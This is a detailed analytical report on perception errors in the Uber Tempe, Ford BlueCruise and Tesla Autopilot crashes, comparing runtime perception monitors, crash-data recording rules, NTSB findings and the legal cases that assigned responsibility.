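After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated how its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber had disabled, would have responded. According to the NTSB, Volvo combined the SUV's recorded position and speed with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Each variation used a walking speed and crossing angle based on the video, and assumed that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed.

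In the simulation, Volvo's system detected Herzberg from 50 metres away, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. With no response from the driver, the SUV avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph, compared with 39 mph in the real crash.

Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so its simulation does not show whether the real camera and radar would have recognised a person in dark clothes pushing a bicycle at night. IIHS research found that pedestrian AEB makes almost no difference on dark roads, but Mill Avenue had street lamps.

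The results also slightly exceed the limits NTSB gives for the system, which responded to pedestrians at car speeds up to 43 mph and could slow the car by up to 28 mph. The SUV was going nearly 44 mph when the simulated braking began, so a cut of 28 mph would have left it at about 16 mph. NTSB does not explain the difference, but the stated limits may be conservative. However, the simulation may underestimate the system's benefit, because a warning at 2.5 seconds might have made the operator look up sooner than she did.

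Volvo's braking system would have helped even if Uber's software had handled uncertainty no better, because it triggered braking independently of that software. The two companies had considered the systems incompatible, partly because the SUV's brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. By December 2018 they had agreed on such a rule, and Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency to prevent interference. Volvo's system then stayed active during Uber's tests.

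### Uber's rerun with newer software

Uber tested its September 2018 software, from six months after the crash, and reported that it classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and predicted that she would cross the SUV's path. The software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. From that point, the SUV could have stopped with steady braking of about 2.6 m/s², well within even Uber's original limits.

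NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes this test as a simulation using sensor data from the crash, but the final report describes a simulation of the circumstances, including the surroundings and the pedestrian's known positions. The difference matters because recorded sensor data contain the noise and gaps that the original software handled poorly, while a reconstructed scene may not.

The new software retained tracking history, no longer waited before emergency braking, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber reported a result only for all three changes together, so it does not show how much each one contributed. The software also included a change to sensor fusion and others that NTSB does not list.

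The three changes all affect steps after classification, so they do not explain why the new software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. The fusion change or an unlisted one may have improved the label. That might have been enough by itself, since even the original software could predict a crossing for someone it steadily labelled a pedestrian. Uber's test is therefore good evidence that the new software could handle this scene, but it provides little evidence of whether the old software would have succeeded if it had handled its uncertainty better.

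Uber's developers also knew about the crash when they prepared the new version, and software can pass one known test without getting better at similar ones. Results for other cases of people pushing bicycles at night, along with the number of needless slowdowns, would have been more convincing.

### Tesla's estimate for poor visibility

NHTSA published Tesla's estimate that its updated degradation detector might have affected three of nine incidents. This is much weaker evidence, because the effect could have been only an earlier alert to the driver. The driver might still not have reacted in time, and the software might still not have detected the vehicle ahead.

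By Tesla's estimate, the update would probably have made no difference in six of the nine. Three out of nine may still overstate how well the update would prevent future crashes, because Tesla began it just after reporting the fatal crash. If Tesla designed the update around known incidents, it would likely do better on those than on new ones.

### Applying runtime checks to the crash logs

A runtime check examines the perception software's output as the car drives. The table shows whether four kinds of check would have raised an alarm, judging from the published logs. It omits the San Antonio crash because the Ford's BlueCruise module recorded no data on it.

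| Check | Tempe | Philadelphia | Steady false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object keeps the same class | Yes, at least 4.2 s before impact | No | No |
| An object does not suddenly appear or vanish | Probably not | 0.4 s before impact at best | No |
| Different sensors agree | Unknown | 0.4 s before impact at best | Only if the sensors make different mistakes |
| A separate detector finds no missed obstacle | No | Impossible without lidar | Only if the main software has missed the object |

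An alarm helps only if it comes early enough and the car responds to it, for example by braking early and gently, which could have helped at Tempe.

### Objects that change class or vanish

In 2018 researchers introduced timed quality temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how detected objects may change over time. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a tool that checks rules in an extended version of this language while the perception software is running. One of their rules applies to any object that is away from the edges of the image:

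confidence now > 0.8 → present in the previous frame with confidence > 0.7

The rule exempts the edges because objects naturally enter and leave the picture there. Another rule requires the boxes drawn around an object in successive frames to overlap by at least 30%. The language can also compare classes, so a developer could add a rule for every object present in both frames:

class now = class in the previous frame

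Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the tool on simulated scenes, including a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road and a partly hidden pedestrian who suddenly stepped out. With ten objects in view, checking the first rule took about half a millisecond, which is fast enough for a moving car. They did not measure how many perception errors the rules caught or how often the rules raised false alarms.

Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, developed a related logic with more spatial rules. Some of the logic's basic checks need no human-labelled data. They also identified a set of rules that software can check efficiently on recordings. Such checks are more useful for finding faults in old test drives than for deciding when to brake.

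At Tempe, the class rule would have fired no later than 4.2 seconds before impact, when the lidar label changed from "other" to "vehicle". The SUV was then about 80 metres away and needed 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits. But a developer might well have exempted changes to or from "other". These changes made up most of the label changes in the Lyft data, and many are harmless, such as when a distant object comes close enough to identify. Every change in Herzberg's label until 2.7 seconds before impact involved "other", so with that exemption the rule could have fired no earlier than 2.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was just under 50 metres away and had only a few metres to spare.

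The rule also works only if the tracker links both detections to the same object. Some trackers start a new track when the class changes, as Autoware's does for certain classes. The change then looks like one object vanishing and another appearing, so the class rule doesn't apply and only a rule about sudden appearances could detect the change.

The Philadelphia log contains little data that could have triggered a useful alarm under these rules. The vehicle that vanished from NTSB's table of fused data was probably the Genesis, so an alarm about it would have concerned the wrong car. The Elantra's sudden appearance would not have triggered the published rule because its confidence was 0. A stricter rule could have triggered an alarm, but only 0.4 seconds before impact.

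### Flickering detections

In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020), Kang, Raghavan and colleagues proposed a simpler way to write such checks. A model assertion is a short piece of ordinary code that checks a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious an apparent error is. They cited the Tempe crash as an example of the errors that assertions are meant to catch.

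One of their assertions fires when an object disappears and returns within a set time, and another when an object appears only briefly. A third fires when three vehicle boxes overlap heavily. A fourth projects the lidar boxes onto the camera image and counts those that match no camera detection. The researchers checked 50 random alarms from each of these four assertions by hand, and 88% to 100% pointed to real model errors.

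Those are good results, but they do not show what share of all errors the assertions caught. An assertion could be right nearly every time it fired and still miss most errors. Kang and colleagues tested the flicker assertion on night-time street video rather than driving data, because their driving dataset had only two frames a second. They gave no separate result for objects changing class on the road, although this was their main example.

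The assertions caught some errors that the model made with very high confidence. In the street video, some wrong detections had higher confidence than about 94% of all detections. A monitor that flagged only low-confidence detections would have missed these errors and many of the label changes in the Lyft data.

However, a real labelling error is usually not a reason to brake. If a parked van's label alternates between "car" and "truck", the alarm is correct, but the van is no more dangerous. A car that braked for every such alarm would brake needlessly far more often than the 88% to 100% precision implies.

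Developers may benefit more from running assertions on recorded drives and retraining the model on the errors they find. Kang and colleagues automatically filled in missing detections and trained a detector on the results, which raised its score on the street video from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100 without any human labelling. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route so often that searching its logs for unstable labels might have revealed, before the crash, the problem with classifying people pushing bicycles. Automatic correction would not have solved that problem, because it uses the object's most common label, and Herzberg's could not have been "pedestrian".

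### False beliefs that stay the same

Consistency checks cannot catch an error that does not change. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before the Tempe crash, Uber's software kept classifying Herzberg as a bicycle and predicting that she would travel along the next lane. A check might have raised an alarm earlier, but nothing in that second would have triggered one. In Philadelphia, the Ford's monitoring software wrongly rated the driver as attentive, with high confidence, for five seconds. Requiring a label to stay stable before the car acts on it would not have corrected either error.

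Detecting this kind of error requires evidence that the error has not affected. The same sensors sometimes provide it a moment later, by showing that an object has not moved as the software predicted. Comparing predictions with later positions could have exposed the errors about Herzberg, about the bus that Cruise's car hit, and about the towed pickup that two Waymo cars hit.

That comparison cannot correct a misjudgment about a stationary object, such as the utility pole that a Waymo car hit, or reveal a car hidden by glare. In those cases the evidence has to come from another sensor, a map or a different way of processing the data.

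### When sensors or models disagree

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a check that compares the objects detected by several perception models. The check covers only a "safe zone" around the vehicle, which reduces alarms about irrelevant objects. The system uses a majority vote to decide which results are reliable and excludes inconsistent ones before combining the rest.

A majority vote is good at removing false alarms, but it can also remove the only correct detection. Suppose three models each miss 30% of stopped cars at night, and their errors are independent. A majority vote misses a car when at least two models miss it, which happens 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6% of the time. A system that responded to a detection by any one model would miss a car only when all three did, which happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. But if each model also reports a nonexistent car in 1% of scenes,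 that system would raise a false alarm in about 3% of scenes, compared with 0.03% for the majority vote.

The NTSB thinks the late detection of the Elantra probably came from radar alone. If so, a majority vote among the sensors could have discarded that detection. A system that slowed down when its sensors disagreed would have responded differently, but based on the logged data, it could not have done so until 0.4 seconds before impact. The radar may have received earlier echoes from the Elantra that never reached the fused data. Checking those raw echoes might have given more warning, but it would also have produced more false alarms.

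For Tempe, the answer depends on what Uber's image software detected, and nobody has published those results. Investigators could not see Herzberg in the camera recordings until about 2 seconds before impact. If the software also missed her until then, comparing its output with lidar could have raised an alarm as early as 5.2 seconds before impact. If the software detected her earlier, the two sensors would have agreed that something was there, and only comparing their labels could have revealed a problem.

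### An obstacle detector that ignores class

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, took a different approach. They left the main driving software unchanged and added a simple lidar program that looks for anything solid, without trying to identify it. The program compares neighbouring laser points in each vertical column and calculates the slope of the line between them:

angle = arctan(difference in height ÷ horizontal distance)

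If two points are 1 metre apart horizontally and differ in height by 2 centimetres, the line between them slopes at about 1 degree and they probably lie on the road. If they are 5 centimetres apart and differ by 60 centimetres, the slope is about 85 degrees and they probably lie on an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues set the threshold at 10 degrees. The program groups the obstacle points and checks whether the main software has detected something in the same place. If it hasn't, and the obstacle could collide with the car within the time needed to stop, the program brakes.

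Because the method uses geometry instead of a trained network, the researchers could calculate when it must detect an obstacle. The highest speed at which the car can always avoid a stationary obstacle is:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here *a* is the braking deceleration, *L* is the processing delay and *D* is the distance available for stopping. In the simulation, with braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit for an obstacle as tall as the back of a car was 17.7 m/s (about 40 mph), which corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 metres. At 72 mph, the speed of the Philadelphia Ford, the formula gives a stopping distance of about 69 metres.

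The researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from a Waymo dataset. Of 7,565 obstacle detections relevant to a possible collision, an automatic comparison counted 7,402 as successful. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and decided that none was a real miss, attributing 153 to inaccurate human-drawn boxes and 10 to the program splitting one vehicle into two. The result is impressive, but many of the detections were of the same objects in successive frames, and the test included no fog or heavy rain.

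They also simulated about 2,400 approaches to a stopped vehicle. In some, they deliberately hid the vehicle from the main software's output. Below the speed limit, the car with the safety program avoided a collision whenever a car that braked from the start could have avoided one.

Bansal and colleagues list Tempe among the crashes that motivated their work, but their published design would probably not have braked there. It overrides the main software only when that software has failed to detect an obstacle, and Uber's software detected Herzberg throughout. The design would probably not have braked for the utility pole in the Waymo crash either, because Waymo's software had detected the pole but given it too low a damage score.

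A version of the simple detector that braked for any solid object on a possible collision course could have helped at Tempe. At 20 m/s, with braking at 7.5 m/s², the SUV needed about 2.7 seconds and 27 metres to stop. If the program projected Herzberg's walking speed forward, it could have identified the danger about 2.7 seconds before impact, when the SUV was still some 50 metres away. But the same rule might make a car brake for a pedestrian who walks towards the kerb and then waits. Telling that person from someone who will step into the road requires the kind of prediction that the simple detector was meant to avoid.

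The Fords had no lidar, so the program could not have run on them. A comparable detector would have needed another way to measure the shape of the road ahead, at more than three times the distance.

### Predicting misses from a network's internal signals

Researchers have recently tried to find missed objects without adding a sensor. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, trained a small network to monitor a lidar object detector. For each frame, the network receives 1,920 statistics, such as averages and extremes, from two of the detector's internal layers. It uses the last four frames to estimate whether the detector is missing a road user in the corridor ahead.

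They tested it on 6,019 frames of recorded driving, about 15% of which contained a miss. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a higher risk score to a random frame with a miss than to a random frame without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The best version scored 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a monitor that used only one frame.

To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor also had to flag 76% of the frames without one. Only about 18% of its alarms would be correct, barely more than the 15% if it flagged every frame. If it caught only half of the frames with a miss, it would still flag 24% of those without one. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight additional signal, not a standalone safety system.

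The detector's own confidence was even less useful, with an AUROC of 0.436, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because the detector misses objects more often in crowded scenes, which also contain more objects that it recognises easily. High confidence in the objects it detects is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't missed any.

### Driving models without object labels

A monitor cannot check whether an object keeps its class if an end-to-end model produces no list of objects. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes writing rules about a model's learned internal representations instead. One of its example rules is that a robot gripper must not drop an object before reaching a deposit box. A similar rule for a car might require that a person near the road remain in the model's representation while in view. Such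 a rule could work only if scenes with and without the person had distinguishable representations.

Access to these internal signals may add less than it seems to. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) trained monitors to predict when an end-to-end model called VAD would plan badly. One monitor used VAD's internal planning signals, and another used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path. The researchers compared VAD's plans with recorded human driving and with the positions of other road users, without letting VAD drive the car.

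| Type of bad plan | AUROC from internal signals | AUROC from motion, command and planned path |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 m from the human driver's path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 |
| Touches the road boundary when the human driver did not | 0.780 | 0.818 |
| Passes within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 |

Adding the internal signals to the second monitor did not clearly improve its results on the first two measures. Both monitors were weakest at predicting when a plan would pass too close to another road user, the error most relevant to these crashes. The monitor with access to VAD's internal signals did no better at this than the second monitor, which had no information about where other road users were.

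## What could investigators establish, and whom did they hold responsible?

No federal rule requires a company to record what its perception software detected before a crash. Investigators depend on what the company chose to store, whether the car saved it, and whether the company will help them read it. In the two Ford crashes, investigators learned much more from the surviving data about the drivers' attention than about the software's errors, and the findings on responsibility also focus more on the drivers.

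### What the cars recorded

After the Tempe crash, Uber gave NTSB investigators a dataset covering the preparations for the trip and about 39 minutes of driving on public roads. Ford's cars stored far less data. The table compares what the investigators obtained and published.

| Before impact | Tempe | Philadelphia | San Antonio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception data | 5.6 seconds | 2 seconds, five readings a second | None |
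| Object covered | The pedestrian | The lead vehicle only | None |
| Class | Every change | Moving or stationary | None |
| Predicted path | Every change | None | None |
| Confidence | Not published | One rating from 0 to 5 | None |
| Forward camera | Continuous video | One small image a second | None |
| Driver | Continuous video | 5 seconds of gaze data, one image | 5 seconds of gaze data, one image |

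Ford suggested that the BlueCruise module in the San Antonio car lost power before it could save its data. Police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, which the NTSB takes as a sign that the car still had power. The module alone could still have lost power, and the agency never established why the data wasn't saved.

Ford also collects some driving data wirelessly, but the continuous data stop five and a half minutes before the San Antonio crash and the evening before the Philadelphia crash. Investigators needed Ford to retrieve and decrypt the data stored in the cars, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier to read the driver-monitoring module. The NTSB said that without this help, neither its own staff nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

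Ford's cars do not record whether Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, is on. The NTSB inferred that it was off in the Philadelphia crash because drivers can set it to exceed the limit by at most 20 mph, and the car was going about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. But the car's map still had the old limit of 55 mph, which would have allowed 75 mph. The inference therefore depends on the camera having read the 45 mph signs. It probably did, since the signs were large and clearly visible, but the car didn't record that either.

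### What the logs leave out

If a log records only the software's final output, investigators lose much of the evidence about what needs fixing, including the alternative classifications, the weak detections the software rejected and the changes in its scores.

In Philadelphia, for example, the log shows no vehicle between 1.6 and 0.6 seconds before impact, although the Elantra was directly ahead. Three different failures would leave the same log. The radar may have received no usable echo, in which case the car needed a better sensor. It may have received a clear echo that the software rejected as a sign or barrier, in which case the filter was at fault. Or the software may have been tracking the Elantra but failed to select it as the lead vehicle.

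The Tempe timeline is much fuller but gives only the labels the classifier chose. It does not show whether the classifier wrongly gave "bicycle" a high confidence score, which would call for better training examples, or gave it a low score that never reached the path predictor. Uber's files may contain these scores, but the NTSB did not publish any.

Storing such data would take little space. Suppose a car tracks 50 objects and saves 20 numbers for each, including position, speed and a score for every class. At four bytes per number and ten readings a second, 30 seconds of data would take up 1.2 megabytes, less than many phone photos. Raw camera and lidar data would need far more. A recorder also has to finish saving during a violent crash, which the San Antonio module evidently did not do. Still, the small size of an object list suggests that commercial secrecy and fear of lawsuits are bigger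 obstacles than storage.

### Rules for crash recorders

Nearly all new American cars have an event data recorder, which saves basic measurements such as speed and braking around the time of a crash. In December 2024 NHTSA extended the required recording from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the rate from two readings a second to ten, but it did not add a requirement to record data on driver assistance. The recorders in both Fords stored whether AEB was on and whether it had requested braking, but only because Ford chose to include this.

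In 2017, after the fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand an automated system's part in a crash, and asked NHTSA to use that definition for new vehicles. In 2020 the NTSB rated their response unacceptable. The two agencies listed a possible rule on partial automation data among their plans in late 2024, then dropped it in 2025.

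The European Union goes further. According to the NTSB, it has required recorders in new passenger models since July 2022, and in all new passenger vehicles since July 2024, to store the state of all safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. A similar rule in the United States would have let police establish quickly that both Fords were steering themselves. It would have added little about perception, because every explanation of the Philadelphia log is compatible with AEB being on and not braking.

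The NTSB's new recommendation has the same limit. It asks NHTSA to require data on whether each system was available, was engaged or would not engage, along with alerts and faults. The list omits object classes, rejected detections and confidence scores, although the NTSB elsewhere calls hazard detection critical information. California law comes closer for automated driving systems. Before a company can deploy such cars to the public, the cars must be able to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but this requirement does not apply to Level 2 cars.

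### Crashes that companies learn about late

NHTSA's reporting order requires a company to report certain Level 2 crashes, but the deadline runs from when the company learns of the crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks after it happened, when its staff read a post by the driver on an owners' forum, and reported it the next day. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when the NTSB called about it. The NTSB had heard of that crash only because a state police officer asked whether it had any experience with BlueCruise.

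The Philadelphia car's emergency-call system started a call about two seconds after impact and sent crash data to Ford. The data did not include whether BlueCruise was on, so Ford could not tell from them whether it had to report the crash.

Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 incidents, about 85% of the total. Ford reported 35, and no other manufacturer reported more than 99. Much of this difference comes from how companies learn of incidents. Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents from data its cars sent automatically. The other 17% is about 415 incidents, still four times as many as any other company reported, so automatic reporting can't explain the whole gap. Tesla's systems may also be used more heavily or crash more often, but the counts don't show which.

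Tesla's own count is incomplete too. According to NHTSA, the company mostly receives data from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. The car also needs a mobile signal and an intact antenna to send the data. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that were missing from Tesla's automatic data. Tesla has also told the agency that limits in its labelling prevent it from consistently identifying which known crashes happened in poor visibility. Nobody can therefore calculate how often perception errors cause any of these systems to crash.

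### Cruise's account of the dragging

Cruise had detailed data on its October 2023 crash in San Francisco but did not at first give regulators a full account. Its early reports to NHTSA omitted that the car had dragged the pedestrian after hitting her. Cruise's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, found that staff had planned to show officials the full video without explaining it. In some meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

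The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. Federal prosecutors took a harsher view, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000, and in return the prosecutors deferred the case. Cruise had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and the California Public Utilities Commission $112,500. All three penalties were for what Cruise had told officials, not for its software losing track of a pedestrian.

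### Benavides v. Tesla

Access to data also became an issue in a lawsuit over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. A man driving a Model S on Autopilot dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026) and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, and severely injured him.

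The victims' lawyers accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. A forensic expert they hired then recovered this evidence. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case*, Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the evidence was there. Whichever account is right, the plaintiffs needed their own expert to obtain data that Tesla's car had recorded. Few crash victims can afford such an expert, and they cannot use an NTSB report in court instead.

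In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault because he was pressing the accelerator and overriding Autopilot's speed control. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it.

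Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August 2026. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) supports the appeal, arguing that the verdict would oblige manufacturers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company can behave very badly while causing only a third of the harm. The foundation also claims that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, which would count against the punitive award if true.

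### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB does not divide responsibility into percentages. It names a probable cause and then the factors that contributed.

| Crash | Probable cause | Contributing: company or system | Contributing: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The operator was watching her phone and did not monitor the road or the system | Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight of operators and measures against complacency, all due to an inadequate safety culture | The impaired pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk; Arizona's weak oversight of testing |
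| San Antonio | The driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and relied too much on BlueCruise | The inability of Ford's systems to detect and respond to the stopped car | The stopped car's position, possibly due to its driver's impairment |
| Philadelphia | The driver was impaired by alcohol, probably distracted by her phone, and relied too much on BlueCruise | Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise | The driver's speed, about 27 mph over the limit |

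The evidence against the Tempe operator was strong. She was streaming a television show, spent about a third of the trip looking down, and glanced at the phone 23 times in the last three minutes. The SUV came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with the pedestrian in plain view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have braked as late as 1.9 seconds after that point and still stopped in time.

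Uber had made such inattention more likely. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each vehicle from two to one, and supervisors rarely checked video from the operator-facing cameras. This operator had completed the same trip 73 times without a crash. Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote in a concurring statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

In its Tempe findings, the NTSB faulted Uber for not adequately managing the risk that its software would misclassify a pedestrian or mispredict her path. The NTSB reasoned that a system under development is bound to fail sometimes, so its danger depends on whether other safeguards catch the failures. The probable cause statement includes neither the unstable classification nor the discarded tracking history.

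In San Antonio, by contrast, the NTSB named the system's failure to detect and respond to the stopped car as a contributing factor, even though that crash had no perception data. The agency left perception out in Philadelphia, where the log shows a very late detection. This is most likely because the Philadelphia driver was so far over the limit that the NTSB could point to speeding as the reason the safety systems had so little chance, while the San Antonio driver was only 5 mph over.

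The San Antonio finding also goes slightly beyond the data. In a footnote, the NTSB attributes the lack of a braking request to the system not detecting a hazard, but the record would look the same if the system had detected one with too little confidence to request braking. "Inability" is also a lenient description of the cruise control's behavior, because Ford had deliberately designed it not to slow for such a car above 65 mph.

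### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot ended in a recall that addressed driver attention rather than detection. In December 2023, after discussions with the agency, Tesla recalled every model equipped with any version of Autopilot. Tesla accepted in its filing that Autopilot's controls might in some circumstances be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. The remedy was a software update that added more checks and alerts. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

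NHTSA attributes the typical frontal crash to two causes: Autopilot encounters something it cannot detect or respond to, and the driver is not paying attention. The recall addressed driver inattention. The agency had good evidence for this cause, because drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks and still crashed, and those who reacted late or not at all were using every version of Tesla's hardware. If one set of sensors had been the main problem, the crashes should have clustered in the cars that had it, though a weakness common to all versions of the software would not produce such a cluster.

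NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called it an outlier, with weak checks on the driver and few limits on where or how the system could operate. Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, then switched its steering off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests the driver is not in control.

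A recall over detection would have been harder to justify than one over weak driver supervision. NHTSA would have had to specify which objects a Level 2 system must detect and from how far away, and no federal standard set such a requirement when Tesla built these cars. To show that supervision was weak, the agency could compare Tesla's checks on drivers with its competitors' and count the drivers who had passed Tesla's checks and crashed.

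### The criminal cases

The operator was the only person convicted over the Tempe crash. In March 2019 the county attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County, who handled the case because local prosecutors had a conflict of interest, found no basis for criminal liability for Uber. She announced this eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture, and her letter did not give her reasons.

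A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial jury heard the evidence about the software or decided how far Uber's choices reduced her guilt.

### Does blaming the driver hide design faults?

An attentive driver can make up for almost any perception error, whether it comes from an unstable label, a weak detection or fog, while a software fix usually addresses only one kind. In a hypothetical case, a system misses 10% of stopped cars, and when it does, an attentive driver fails to react 1% of the time and a distracted driver 50% of the time. The car then hits 0.1% of stopped cars with the attentive driver and 5% with the distracted one. Halving the system's misses would lower the distracted driver's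 rate only to 2.5%.

This comparison assumes that something can keep drivers attentive. If they are distracted half the time, the car hits about 2.6% of stopped cars. Better monitoring that reduced distraction to 40% of the time would lower that figure to 2.1%, whereas halving the system's misses would lower it to 1.3%. To match that, monitoring would have to cut distraction to about a quarter of the time. The NTSB itself cites decades of research showing that people are bad at supervising automation and watch it less the better it works.

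Safety engineers have long criticised explanations that end with the operator's error. Nancy Leveson of MIT argues that human error is a symptom of a system that needs redesigning. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine they only partly control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The Tempe operator partly fits this description. Uber's software gave her no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had designed it to hold back braking so that she could act. But she also chose to watch a show while supervising a test vehicle, against company rules, so she is a less sympathetic example than an operator who was trying to watch the road.

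In its findings, the NTSB held Uber's safety culture responsible for conditions that led to the operator's distraction, and it criticised the ban on braking to lessen an unavoidable impact. These findings are a good reply to the charge that the agency ignores design. Its recommendations are a better test of its priorities, though, because that is where it states what it wants changed.

By that test, the critics have a point. After Tempe, the NTSB made six recommendations to NHTSA, Arizona, an association of state motor vehicle officials and Uber, covering safety plans, permits and operator monitoring. After the Ford crashes, it made six new ones on data, crash notification, driver monitoring, speed control, keeping AEB switched on and federal guidelines. It did not use any of them to ask Ford to improve its detection of stopped vehicles or drop its 65 mph rule. The NTSB could answer that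 the new federal braking standard already deals with detection, but that standard covers AEB and would leave the cruise control rule in place.

Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk offered a way to connect the two sides in a 2019 paper on road testing. They argued that human supervision is a credible safeguard only if the supervisor is alert, can handle the failures that occur, and faces failures that people can realistically catch. The third condition depends on the software. Rare, silent failures do not keep a supervisor alert the way frequent, obvious ones do. Uber's software forecast the wrong path for more than four seconds without any sign to the operator, on a route she had completed dozens of times. By this standard, its perception errors were part of the reason supervision failed.

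The NTSB's report describes the loss of tracking history clearly enough for other developers to check their own software for the same fault, but the agency did not recommend that they do so.
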